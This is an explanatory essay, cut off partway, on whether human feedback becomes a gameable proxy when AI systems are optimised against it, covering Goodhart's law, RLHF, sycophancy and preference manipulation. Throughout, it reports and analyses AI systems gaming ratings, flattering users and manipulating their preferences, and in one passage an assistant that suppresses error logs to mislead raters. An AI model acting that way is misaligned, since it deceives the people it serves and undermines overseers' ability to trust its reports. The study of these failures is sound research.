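# Whether feedback from affected people becomes another gameable proxy under optimisation pressure

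## The proposal to ask affected people, and the objection to it

Many AI systems are built by optimisation, in which developers choose a number and a training process adjusts the system to raise it. That number is rarely what the developers care about. The developers of a video site may hope to show people videos they will be glad they watched, but have to measure hours of viewing instead. When the number rises and the benefit does not, a common suggestion is to ask the people affected whether the system does them good, and to use their answers to guide its development. The objection is that their answers become another number to optimise. A system trained to win approval may do so by flattering people, misleading them, or changing what they want.

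### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics. Understanding is the *true goal*, but nobody can measure it directly, so the school uses exam scores as a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in. Scores track understanding fairly well when teachers teach as they would without pressure to raise them. Then the authorities tie teachers' jobs to scores. Teachers drill past papers and drop whatever the exam leaves out, and a few alter answer sheets. Scores rise without any gain in understanding. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the authorities push for higher scores. *Gaming* is raising scores without improving understanding. It doesn't require bad intent, so a teacher who sincerely believes in drilling is also gaming the exam.

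The general observation is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The more popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern spread it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

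### The proposal

Thomas and Uminsky argue that AI makes this old problem worse, because training a model means optimising a measure. Their main AI example is YouTube, where Google treated hours of viewing as a sign that viewers were happy. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying stay on YouTube.

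Thomas and Uminsky propose that organisations use several metrics and avoid reducing them to one score. They also recommend combining the numbers with qualitative accounts and involving a range of stakeholders, "including those who will be most impacted", from the start of a metric's design. They borrow questions from an ethics toolkit for engineers about whose interests the designers have simply assumed and which people the product will affect indirectly.

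The reason for asking is mainly that affected people know things developers do not. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, an earlier blog post, observes that most teachers could have foreseen what would follow from judging teachers on test scores. Official guidance takes a similar line. A voluntary guide from the US government's standards institute, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), asks organisations to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, a page that reproduces companion guidance to the framework, explains that many effects of a system may be invisible to the people who build and deploy it. (Some would consult affected people even if they judged badly, because they have a right to be heard; that is a separate argument.)

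Thomas and Uminsky want affected people to help choose and monitor the metrics, which is much broader than training a system on people's ratings. But human judgement most often reaches AI systems in this form, and the objection applies most strongly to ratings.

### Who answers, and in what form

"Feedback" can come from three groups of people who are easily confused. When a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, the loan officer is a user. The applicant may never touch the system, yet its output decides whether she gets the loan. A paid annotator may have compared sample outputs during the system's training. NIST explicitly distinguishes end users, who work with a system for some purpose, from affected individuals and communities, who "do not necessarily interact" with it.

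Much of the feedback that shapes language models comes from annotators. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, and asks whether such workers follow their instructions or their own values. Annotators also differ demographically from the public. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite OpenAI's report that roughly half its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI also selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers' judgements. A flaw in annotators' ratings is therefore only indirect evidence about what affected people would say if asked.

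The form of the question varies as much as the people asked. Lambert describes the quick forms at the top of the table below. The framework and the guidance on myctrl.tools cover most of the slower ones.

| Form | What the person does | Who usually gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit signal | Asks for a new answer, closes the tab, writes an angry reply | Users, often without knowing it |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Marks one answer as good or bad | Users |
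| Rating | Scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 5 | Users and annotators |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers | Annotators, sometimes users |
| Report or appeal | Describes a fault or contests a decision | Users and affected non-users |
| Interview or user research | Explains how the system works out in daily life | Users and affected non-users |
| Citizens' panel | Hears evidence, discusses it with others, makes recommendations | Members of the public, often drawn by lot |

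Quick forms of feedback, such as a thumbs-up button, are easy to collect and produce numbers that a computer can optimise for directly. Slower forms produce words, which somebody has to read and act on. People who are affected by the system but never use it have no button to press.

### How ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to turn judgements into training. In outline it runs as follows.

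1. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions and have it write two or more answers to the same request.
2. Raters read the answers and mark the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score.
4. The first model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step repeats many times, and no person need read the answers.

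In the usual version of the third step, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being preferred. In the fourth step, developers maximise the average score minus λ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A smaller λ penalises this movement less, which allows more optimisation pressure.

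*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the training thus maximises a model of human judgement, not the judgement itself. This leaves two gaps that a system can exploit. The first is between the reward model and the raters. Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly, though no rater would. The second is between what raters like and what is in their interests. Flattery exploits this second gap, because raters do like it. A perfect reward model would close the first gap but not the second, since it would accurately predict how much raters like flattery.

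Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that heavy optimisation against a reward model eventually lowers true performance. *The Veto Variable* notes, however, that they measured true performance with another fixed reward model standing in for people. Their result therefore concerns the first gap, while the objection to asking people concerns the second.

### The objection in three premises

The objection can be set out like this:

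1. Feedback is a measurement of a judgement.
2. The judgement can differ from the person's interest.
3. A strong optimiser will find the difference.

A system under strong pressure to get better feedback will therefore come to get it in ways that do not serve the people who give it. Casper and colleagues make a similar point: "Humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed." They class the problem as fundamental, meaning that nobody can fully solve it while still using RLHF.

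The first premise is hard to dispute, because a thumbs-up records what someone thought of one answer at one moment, through one interface. The second premise is only that judgement and interest *can* differ, and they do so in at least four ways.

A rater may enjoy flattery. *Sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, needs no false belief on the rater's part; someone can half-notice the flattery and still press the button. (OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 for this fault.)

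A rater may also be wrong about the facts. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators used flat images to judge a simulated robot hand moving in three dimensions. The annotators could not tell whether the hand was reaching for the object or had merely moved into their line of sight, and the training produced the second behaviour. A confident tone can mislead raters of text in a similar way.

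The system might also change what the rater wants. Thomas and Uminsky quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's analogy of a school cafeteria on autopilot, which detects that children like sugar, fat and salt and loads each new plate with them. As the children get used to the food, the cafeteria makes it sweeter and saltier still. The analogy proves nothing about real systems, but in it a child who asks for more sugar at the end of term is reporting her present tastes accurately. If anything has gone wrong, it is her tastes, and it is not obvious whether her earlier or later standard should count.

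Finally, the rater may be unable to judge the outcome because the task is too technical or the result is years away. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people who had unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors.

The four problems need different remedies. Better information helps someone who is wrong about the facts but may not help someone who likes compliments. Waiting for the consequences helps when they eventually appear, but someone whose tastes have changed by then will judge them by the new tastes.

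### Whether optimisation finds the difference

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) supports it with a small worked example. A model can give three answers to a request, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant appeal.

| Answer | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Reward | Share of output at the start |
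|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 49% |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Third | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 2% |

Anyone who checked this reward against ordinary output would approve of it, because the good answer beats the mediocre one and the bad answer hardly ever appears. Under RLHF, each answer's new share of the output is proportional to its old share times e^(reward/λ), so a lower λ means more optimisation pressure. Average quality starts at 0.74. With λ at 0.04, the good answer makes up about 91% of the output and average quality rises to 0.86. With λ at 0.005, the bad answer makes up 69% and quality drops to 0.55. With still more pressure, quality falls towards 0.4. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, gives the general explanation that proxy and goal go together within the range of typical outputs, and that optimising too hard leaves that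 range.

The example is built with the flaw that optimisation then exploits, so it shows that the third premise can hold, but not how often it does. If the third answer's irrelevant appeal had been 0.9 instead of 1.0, its reward would have been 0.60, and full pressure would have led to the best answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target; the outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. It recommends testing a proxy under the pressure it will face. Some metric designers even welcome gaming. *EngThrive* (2026), which concerns the productivity of software engineers, recommends metrics that people can game only by doing the work better.

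"Will find" is therefore too strong as a universal claim. "Will find, if the difference is within reach and exploiting it is rewarded" is more accurate, and for flattery both conditions seem easy to meet.

Even if the objection is right and people's approval is a flawed target, it could still be a better one than watch time. Casper and colleagues criticise human feedback, but they also credit it with reducing gaming relative to goals that designers write by hand.

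### Feedback as a target and feedback as a check

The third premise applies only when feedback is optimised for, and much feedback never is. *EngThrive* distinguishes a measure, which describes something, from a metric, which is a measure for which an organisation has set a target. The same thumbs-up rating can be either. Lambert notes that some applications train future models on users' preferences, while others use those preferences only to compare models.

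Suppose a company trains a system on watch time and surveys users twice a year about whether they are glad they spent those hours watching. Training does not use the survey, so nothing in it rewards the system for pleasing respondents, and a fall in satisfaction while viewing rises is informative. The third premise therefore largely does not apply to feedback used this way, but the second still does. Respondents who cannot judge a long-term effect when rating answers cannot judge it in a survey either, and viewing may have changed their tastes even though nobody was optimising for the survey.

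*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up. In a small study the predictions agreed well with the developers' main reward model, but the developers judged them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to press it after a final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also pressed it during goodbyes that included thanks and good wishes, so the predictor favoured flattery. After one failed experiment, the developers kept the predictions as an additional score for ranking candidate answers. Ranking still applies some pressure, but it can only select from answers the model already produces.

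A check can also become a target without anyone changing the training code. If managers release only the versions that raise the survey score, they are selecting for the score, though over a few dozen versions rather than millions of answers. Letting the feedback decide nothing would prevent this, but the consultation could then become a formality. In a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Thomas argued that projects must incorporate stakeholders' feedback as well as collect it, and the summary includes a complaint about an Indigenous consultation that served only to "check off a box". A panel with the power to halt a release has real influence, which gives developers a reason to win it over, but they cannot ask it to judge a million candidate answers overnight.

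## Theory: when maximising approval departs from people's interests

Researchers have used simplified mathematical models to work out when maximising people's approval stops serving their interests, and the results only partly support the objection. Depending on the model, maximising approval can serve people well, stop helping them at some point, or harm them.

### Dividing effort between quality and impression

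Suppose a system divides 10 units of effort between quality and impression. It puts q units into making its answers more correct and useful, and m units into compliments and a confident tone. The true value to the user is 2√q, but the user's rating is 2√q + b√m, where b measures how strongly impression sways the user. Because of the square roots, each further unit of effort on either one adds less than the one before.

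The rating is highest when a little more effort would add the same amount to it whether spent on quality or on impression. The gain per unit of effort is 1/√q for quality and b/(2√m) for impression. Setting these equal gives m = (b²/4)q, and since q + m = 10, q = 40/(4 + b²).

| b | Quality q | Impression m | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 7.07 |
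| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 14.14 |

When the system maximises the rating, a user with b = 4, who is easier to impress than a user with b = 1, gives twice the rating but gets half the value. Now suppose that, for a single user, the system starts with its effort split evenly between quality and impression, which gives a value of 4.47. If b = 1, maximising the rating moves effort into quality and raises the value to 5.66. If b = 4, it moves effort into impression and lowers the value to 2.83, although the rating rises from 13.42 to 14.14. Developers who see only ratings cannot tell these cases apart, because the rating rises in both.

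A small flaw in the rating can do serious damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a setting in which the proxy gives some credit for time spent at a stopover on the way to the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 100 points but is possible only once in 1,000 steps, and that the proxy also gives 5 points for each step spent at the stopover. Reaching the goal repeatedly earns only about 0.1 points a step, so the policy that scores best on the proxy never leaves the stopover. Learners who give a language app a little credit for the feeling of progress could create the same incentive. The result depends on the long wait to reach the goal, which makes a small steady reward add up to more than a large rare one.

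### Four ways for a rating to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a goal and its proxy, and all four can affect ratings.

| Variant | How the relationship breaks | Example with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for error | The top-rated answer out of a thousand owes part of its rating to luck |
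| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases unlike the ones where proxy and goal went together | Detailed answers are usually better, but training produces answers so long that raters stop checking the details |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy, or a cause of it, in a way that bypasses the goal | A company preselects five stars on its rating form |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the proxy | A seller buys favourable reviews |

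The regressional variant affects every inexact measure, but is the mildest. In the simplest model, a rating is the true value plus random noise. If the two vary equally and follow normal distributions, an answer rated 4 points above average has an expected true value 2 points above average. Choosing it is still the right decision, and anyone who knows how noisy the ratings are can discount them, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this variant the easiest to beat. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning once optimisation moves beyond familiar cases.

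Flattery by a trained system fits best under the adversarial heading, as an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. In the cobra effect, someone ties an agent's incentives to a metric, and the agent raises the metric through a cause that nobody had observed or that had not varied before. Flattery could be such a cause. If all the answers in the original data flattered the user about equally, flattery could not explain any difference in their ratings, so developers could not learn from those data how much raters like it.

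### Why rare, large errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. They find that the effect of stricter selection on the goal depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy one.

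When the error is independent of the goal, they find three patterns:

- **Normal error, with a normally distributed goal.** The correlation between measure and goal among the top options fades, but extremely slowly. Maximising the measure remains worthwhile for a long time.
- **Exponential error, with a goal that has an upper limit.** The goal improves and then levels off. Further selection is useless but harmless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law.
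- **Power-law error, with a goal that has an upper limit.** The tail is heavy. The goal improves at first, then falls back towards its average without any selection. Among the top options the correlation turns negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

The negative correlation arises because, when errors follow a power law, an option that needs a larger error to pass a high threshold tends to overshoot it by more. Bad options need larger errors than good ones, so the bad options that pass tend to score higher. For example, with one such error distribution, a threshold of 10, and goal values between 0 and 1, worthless options that pass score 15 on average and perfect ones score 14.5.

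Strict selection can be counterproductive even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that this can happen at a correlation of 0.9 once selection is stricter than the top 49%. They estimate that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

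Their main results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the quality of the option. That is doubtful for ratings, because a system with a poor answer may gain more from hiding its faults. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption in two cases. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the measure, however goal and error are related. If they are unrelated and the goal's variance is four times the error's, each extra point on the measure corresponds to about four-fifths of a point on the goal. This is a "benign" Goodhart's law because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure fades to zero among the top options.

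In the other case, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors occur on the least valuable options. Maximising the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the outcome depends on which options have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

For ratings, the important question is whether a bad answer can occasionally score far above its worth. A five-star scale limits how far because it has a maximum, but a reward model's score usually doesn't.

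### Features that the rating leaves out

A rating can also be accurate about everything it covers and still omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valued features that compete for limited resources. A person gives a machine a proxy that rewards only some of them. The paper's first theorem shows that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the machine could still raise the proxy by moving resources from that feature to a rewarded one, so the state would not be final.

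The model's example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality scores about 7.1 on each of them and zero on the other two. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

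Neglecting a feature does little harm if its minimum is tolerable. Their second theorem therefore gives conditions under which harm is certain: pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Under these conditions, full optimisation of any fixed, incomplete proxy leaves the person below whatever level of value one cares to name. (The guarantee of harm lapses if people can update the proxy along the way.)

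Ratings omit features mainly because raters do not notice them, as with a slow loss of privacy, or because the features affect people who were not asked. If only users rate a system, the ratings omit its effects on non-users. In the effort example, a third use of effort that benefited only non-users would receive none, however resistant users were to flattery. This favours asking a wider range of affected people, although the theorem would still apply if the wider survey omitted something. The theorem assumes that features compete, so it does not apply where the same work serves both users and everyone else, because neglecting non-users would then save no effort.

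### Raters who see only part of what happened

Many AI systems now do much of their work out of sight, browsing the web or running programs before they report back. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when raters see only part of this work. In the paper's model, raters infer what happened from what they can see and prefer whichever outcome seems better on that basis. Ordinary RLHF then maximises how good the system's behaviour looks to raters, which can differ from how good it is.

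In one of their examples, an AI assistant must install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The second installation may fail and print an error, but the assistant can suppress error messages, which leaves the log empty. An empty log could also mean that the assistant never attempted the second installation. If the rater thinks this is more likely, suppressing errors looks better than reporting them, and training rewards it.

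A more suspicious rater can instead reward the assistant for showing work that the user would rather not see. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant switches on detailed logging, which produces pages of output. If the rater suspects that the assistant skipped any installation missing from the log, training rewards that output. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

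Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a system looks better because it makes the rater overestimate it more. They call it *overjustification* when a system makes the rater underestimate it less but actually performs worse. Their proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that developers have unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, if the best-looking behaviour is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures when compared with truly optimal behaviour that looks less good.

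The analysis generously assumes a single rater with fixed values, whose choices follow consistently from their beliefs. Real raters probably fall short of this. There is no gap between maximising approval and serving the rater's interests if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves in general and reasons perfectly, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

If developers knew what raters believe on seeing each log, they could try to correct for the raters' limited view by working backwards from the ratings to what raters value. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A corrected method found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Collecting more ratings cannot always supply the missing information. If a successful installation looks the same with error messages on or off, no number of ratings will show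 how much the user minds having them off. Raters then need to see more, and Lang and colleagues suggest combining quick ratings with some full inspections, which take more effort.

### How a slight bias becomes flattery

Even a rater who has full information may prefer answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how this preference passes from raters to a trained model in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider requests in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

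RLHF weights each answer by e^(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means more optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement with the user more common exactly when answers that agree have a higher average value of e^(reward/λ) than answers that correct the user. Under weak pressure, this condition holds when agreeing answers have a higher average reward, but under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if the average reward for agreeing is lower.

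Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 55% of the time. The usual reward model would then score the agreeing answer 0.2 points higher. Let λ be the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. If all agreeing answers score alike and all corrections score alike, training with λ = 1 raises agreement from 20% to 23%, and training with λ = 0.1 raises it to 65%. A bias that would be hard to notice in the ratings can therefore more than triple how often the model agrees with the false belief. If the model never agreed with the belief before training, the bias would have no effect.

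The reward depends on both how often and how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction. In a hypothetical example, raters compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They choose nine of the answers 60% of the time and the tenth, an absurd one, 1% of the time. Overall, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because their strong preference against the absurd answer outweighs their mild preferences for the other nine. Weak optimisation would then reduce agreement.

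To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger batch increased sycophancy on those prompts but reduced it on the rest, so optimising for approval made the model more honest on most prompts. Because the scores came from reward models, some of the preference for agreement may reflect errors in those models rather than the raters' bias.

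Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the request rates the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. They did not test this. If they are right, replacing paid annotators with affected users would make sycophancy worse.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires an automatic detector of agreement. The detector is another proxy, and training against it could exploit its mistakes.

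### Systems that influence the answer

In the models above, people judge by a fixed standard, but a system that keeps learning from people while it acts may be able to affect what they tell it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as the right goal. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who wants the higher reward asks the mother.

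Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable* because the learner's own actions shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. They show that a learner can even accept a guaranteed loss to rig the process. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, the child still asks her and gets 9, although not losing that point would have served either goal better. The learner may also avoid asking. When both parents would have said "doctor", a simulated agent went straight for the banker's money without asking, which left its goal officially undecided.

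A safe learning process would be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the answers only reveal facts the learner cannot alter. For example, a system told to follow the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal, but a system told to follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour could write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process which people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". This is a problem for the proposal to keep consulting affected people, which is appealing partly because it lets them change the system's goal. The result applies most directly when the system can choose whom to ask and when. If developers choose the raters and collect the ratings in batches, the system has less opportunity to rig them.

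The system might also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if a recommender kept showing them to him. Measured by Bob's satisfaction, the system loses 100 points for the first one it shows him and gains 100 for each later one. A system that maximises over three or more steps Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

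Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change once, irreversibly. If the system could keep the changed person more satisfied on average than the original one, then over a long enough period the best policy is to change them. Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses people's trust only later.

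Judging the system by the person's original preferences instead can lock people into views they would have outgrown. If Bob believed in conspiracies when developers recorded his preferences, the system would work to keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing. They point out that the same equations can describe influence that most people would welcome, so the mathematics alone cannot determine which version of Bob should count.

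El-Mhamdi and Hoang connect changing preferences to their work on the tails of distributions. They simulated a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the system has shown, and compared 100,000 recommendation algorithms using a test that underestimated the drift. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the scores the algorithms would get with the simulated user. The algorithm with the best test score, 61,099, scored only 986 with that user, while the best available algorithm would have scored 56,539. They caution that this simple example is not compelling evidence of what happens in practice.

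### The size of the gap, and the alternative

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*) estimated how common such failures are by optimising proxy rewards in many small simulated environments. They varied how far the proxies were from the true rewards and increased the optimisation pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on the environments and proxies they chose, and the experiments involved no human raters.

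Researchers have to measure the corresponding number for people, because no theorem gives it. In the effort example, everything depends on b, and researchers cannot work out from algebra whether a typical user's b is nearer 1 or 4, or whether it falls as the user gets to know the system. They also have to measure the tail of the errors in people's ratings, the share of a system's work that people see, and how fast their preferences shift.

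The theorems also do not show that a fixed metric would do better, since most of them apply to any imperfect proxy, whether it is human feedback or an automatic measurement. Suppose the alternative to ratings is watch time, which equals √q + 4√m. Maximising it gives a true value of 1.53, so even the easily impressed user with b = 4 would be better off with ratings, which give 2.83. If watch time were √q + √m instead, maximising it would give 4.47, which is better than ratings for the user with b = 4 but not for the user with b = 1.

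## Theory: whether people who can change their standards are harder to game

Most of the models above assume that the target stays the same while the system optimises for it. Watch time is a *fixed metric* because designers choose it in advance and it doesn't change in response to the system. A person can be an *adaptive evaluator*, who changes their standards after seeing what the system does. For example, a user may enjoy a chatbot's compliments for a month, then tire of them and start rating them lower. If people routinely change their standards like this, their feedback should be harder to game than watch time.

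A fixed metric is vulnerable partly because others can plan around it. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of electricity markets where a program sets prices by known criteria. A power plant's owner can time maintenance to move prices in their favour, as Enron legally did. A regulator who notices the pattern can change the criteria, while the program just applies them.

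People also apply standards they have never stated, and a company cannot easily plan around a rule it does not know. Unstated standards give less protection against RLHF, which can find what raters reward even if the raters could not put it into words. The more important advantage is that people can change the target once they see where the system is heading.

### Changing the proxy along the way

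Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how badly a fixed, incomplete proxy can turn out, but they also prove a more hopeful result. In that setting, a person inspects the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. The proxy still covers only some of the features the person values.

Regular inspection is not enough to guarantee a good result, because the machine might destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before the first check. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* machine, which reduces omitted features only as much as it must to free resources for the rewarded ones. The person rewards the features where a little more resource would currently add the most value. Raising this proxy raises true value as long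 as the world stays close to the state in which the person chose it, so the person chooses again before the world moves too far.

Their recommender example shows why timing matters. Four scores depend on the same limited resources. Suppose advertising revenue and engagement quality start at 1, while content diversity and community well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. Extra resources add most to the lowest scores, so the operators reward revenue and engagement quality. The system then raises both by a point a week and takes equally from the other two.

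| Week | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

Operators who check after four weeks can switch the system off at the best possible total, but if they check only every six weeks, they find the total back at 16. If they then reward the two neglected features at the same speed, they are back where they began after six more weeks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the machine to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and to leave people able to change the proxy.

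If the proxy can cover only two features, the guarantee ends early, once the three features most in need are tied. With three scores of 4 and one of 7.2, the total is 19.2, and no choice of two features is certain to bring it closer to 20.

The person in this model sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly what they value. Their only limitation is that they cannot include everything they value in the proxy. The result therefore addresses the concern that a rating leaves out features, but it does not help a rater who is misled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work.

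### Judgement as a correction to distorted measures

Economists have studied a similar choice in employment, where firms can base pay on a number or on a supervisor's judgement. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, begin with firms that "got what they paid for". At Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received. Sears paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. The Sears scheme already included human approval, since customers had to consent to every repair, but they could not tell which repairs they needed.

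Many firms add a supervisor's judgement to numerical measures of performance. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, paid workers about half their income for the quantity they produced. The other half was a year-end bonus, based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation.

In Baker and colleagues' model, the worker knows when effort will raise the measure by more than it raises the firm's value, and works too hard at those times. If the firm has only the measure, it should weaken the incentive to 1/(1 + v) of the rate it would pay on a perfect measure, where v is the variance of the distortion. With v = 1, it should pay half. A supervisor who can recognise the distortion afterwards can do better. If effort raised the measure twice as much as it raised value, the supervisor pays half the normal rate for that period. A worker who expects this has no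 reason to work too hard in such periods. The firm therefore lets everyone know what it measures but deliberately leaves the exact reward to the supervisor's judgement.

Courts cannot enforce a promise to judge fairly, so workers have to trust the firm not to invent faults as an excuse to keep the bonus. In the model, the firm keeps its word only because breaking it would lose the workers' future cooperation. A very good objective measure can make judgement unworkable, because the firm can fall back on the measure after breaking its word. A middling measure can make judgement more workable, because it makes the relationship more profitable and so more worth preserving. For some parameter values, the measure and judgement are workable only together. An AI system in training cannot refuse to work for an evaluator it distrusts, so this part of the theory applies less directly. The correction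 after the fact does carry over to AI, and it supports Thomas and Uminsky's advice to combine metrics with qualitative accounts.

Supervisors can correct only the distortions they see. In Baker and colleagues' model, the best contract relies less on the supervisor's judgement when that judgement is less accurate. They illustrate this with a composite law firm from a business-school case. While the firm was small, its founders watched the partners work and divided the profits as they saw fit. As it grew, an elected committee knew less about each partner, and dissatisfied partners pressed for objective data such as billable hours. The committee used the data but never gave each measure a fixed weight, because it feared that partners would tailor their work to the formula.

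### Effort spent on the evaluator

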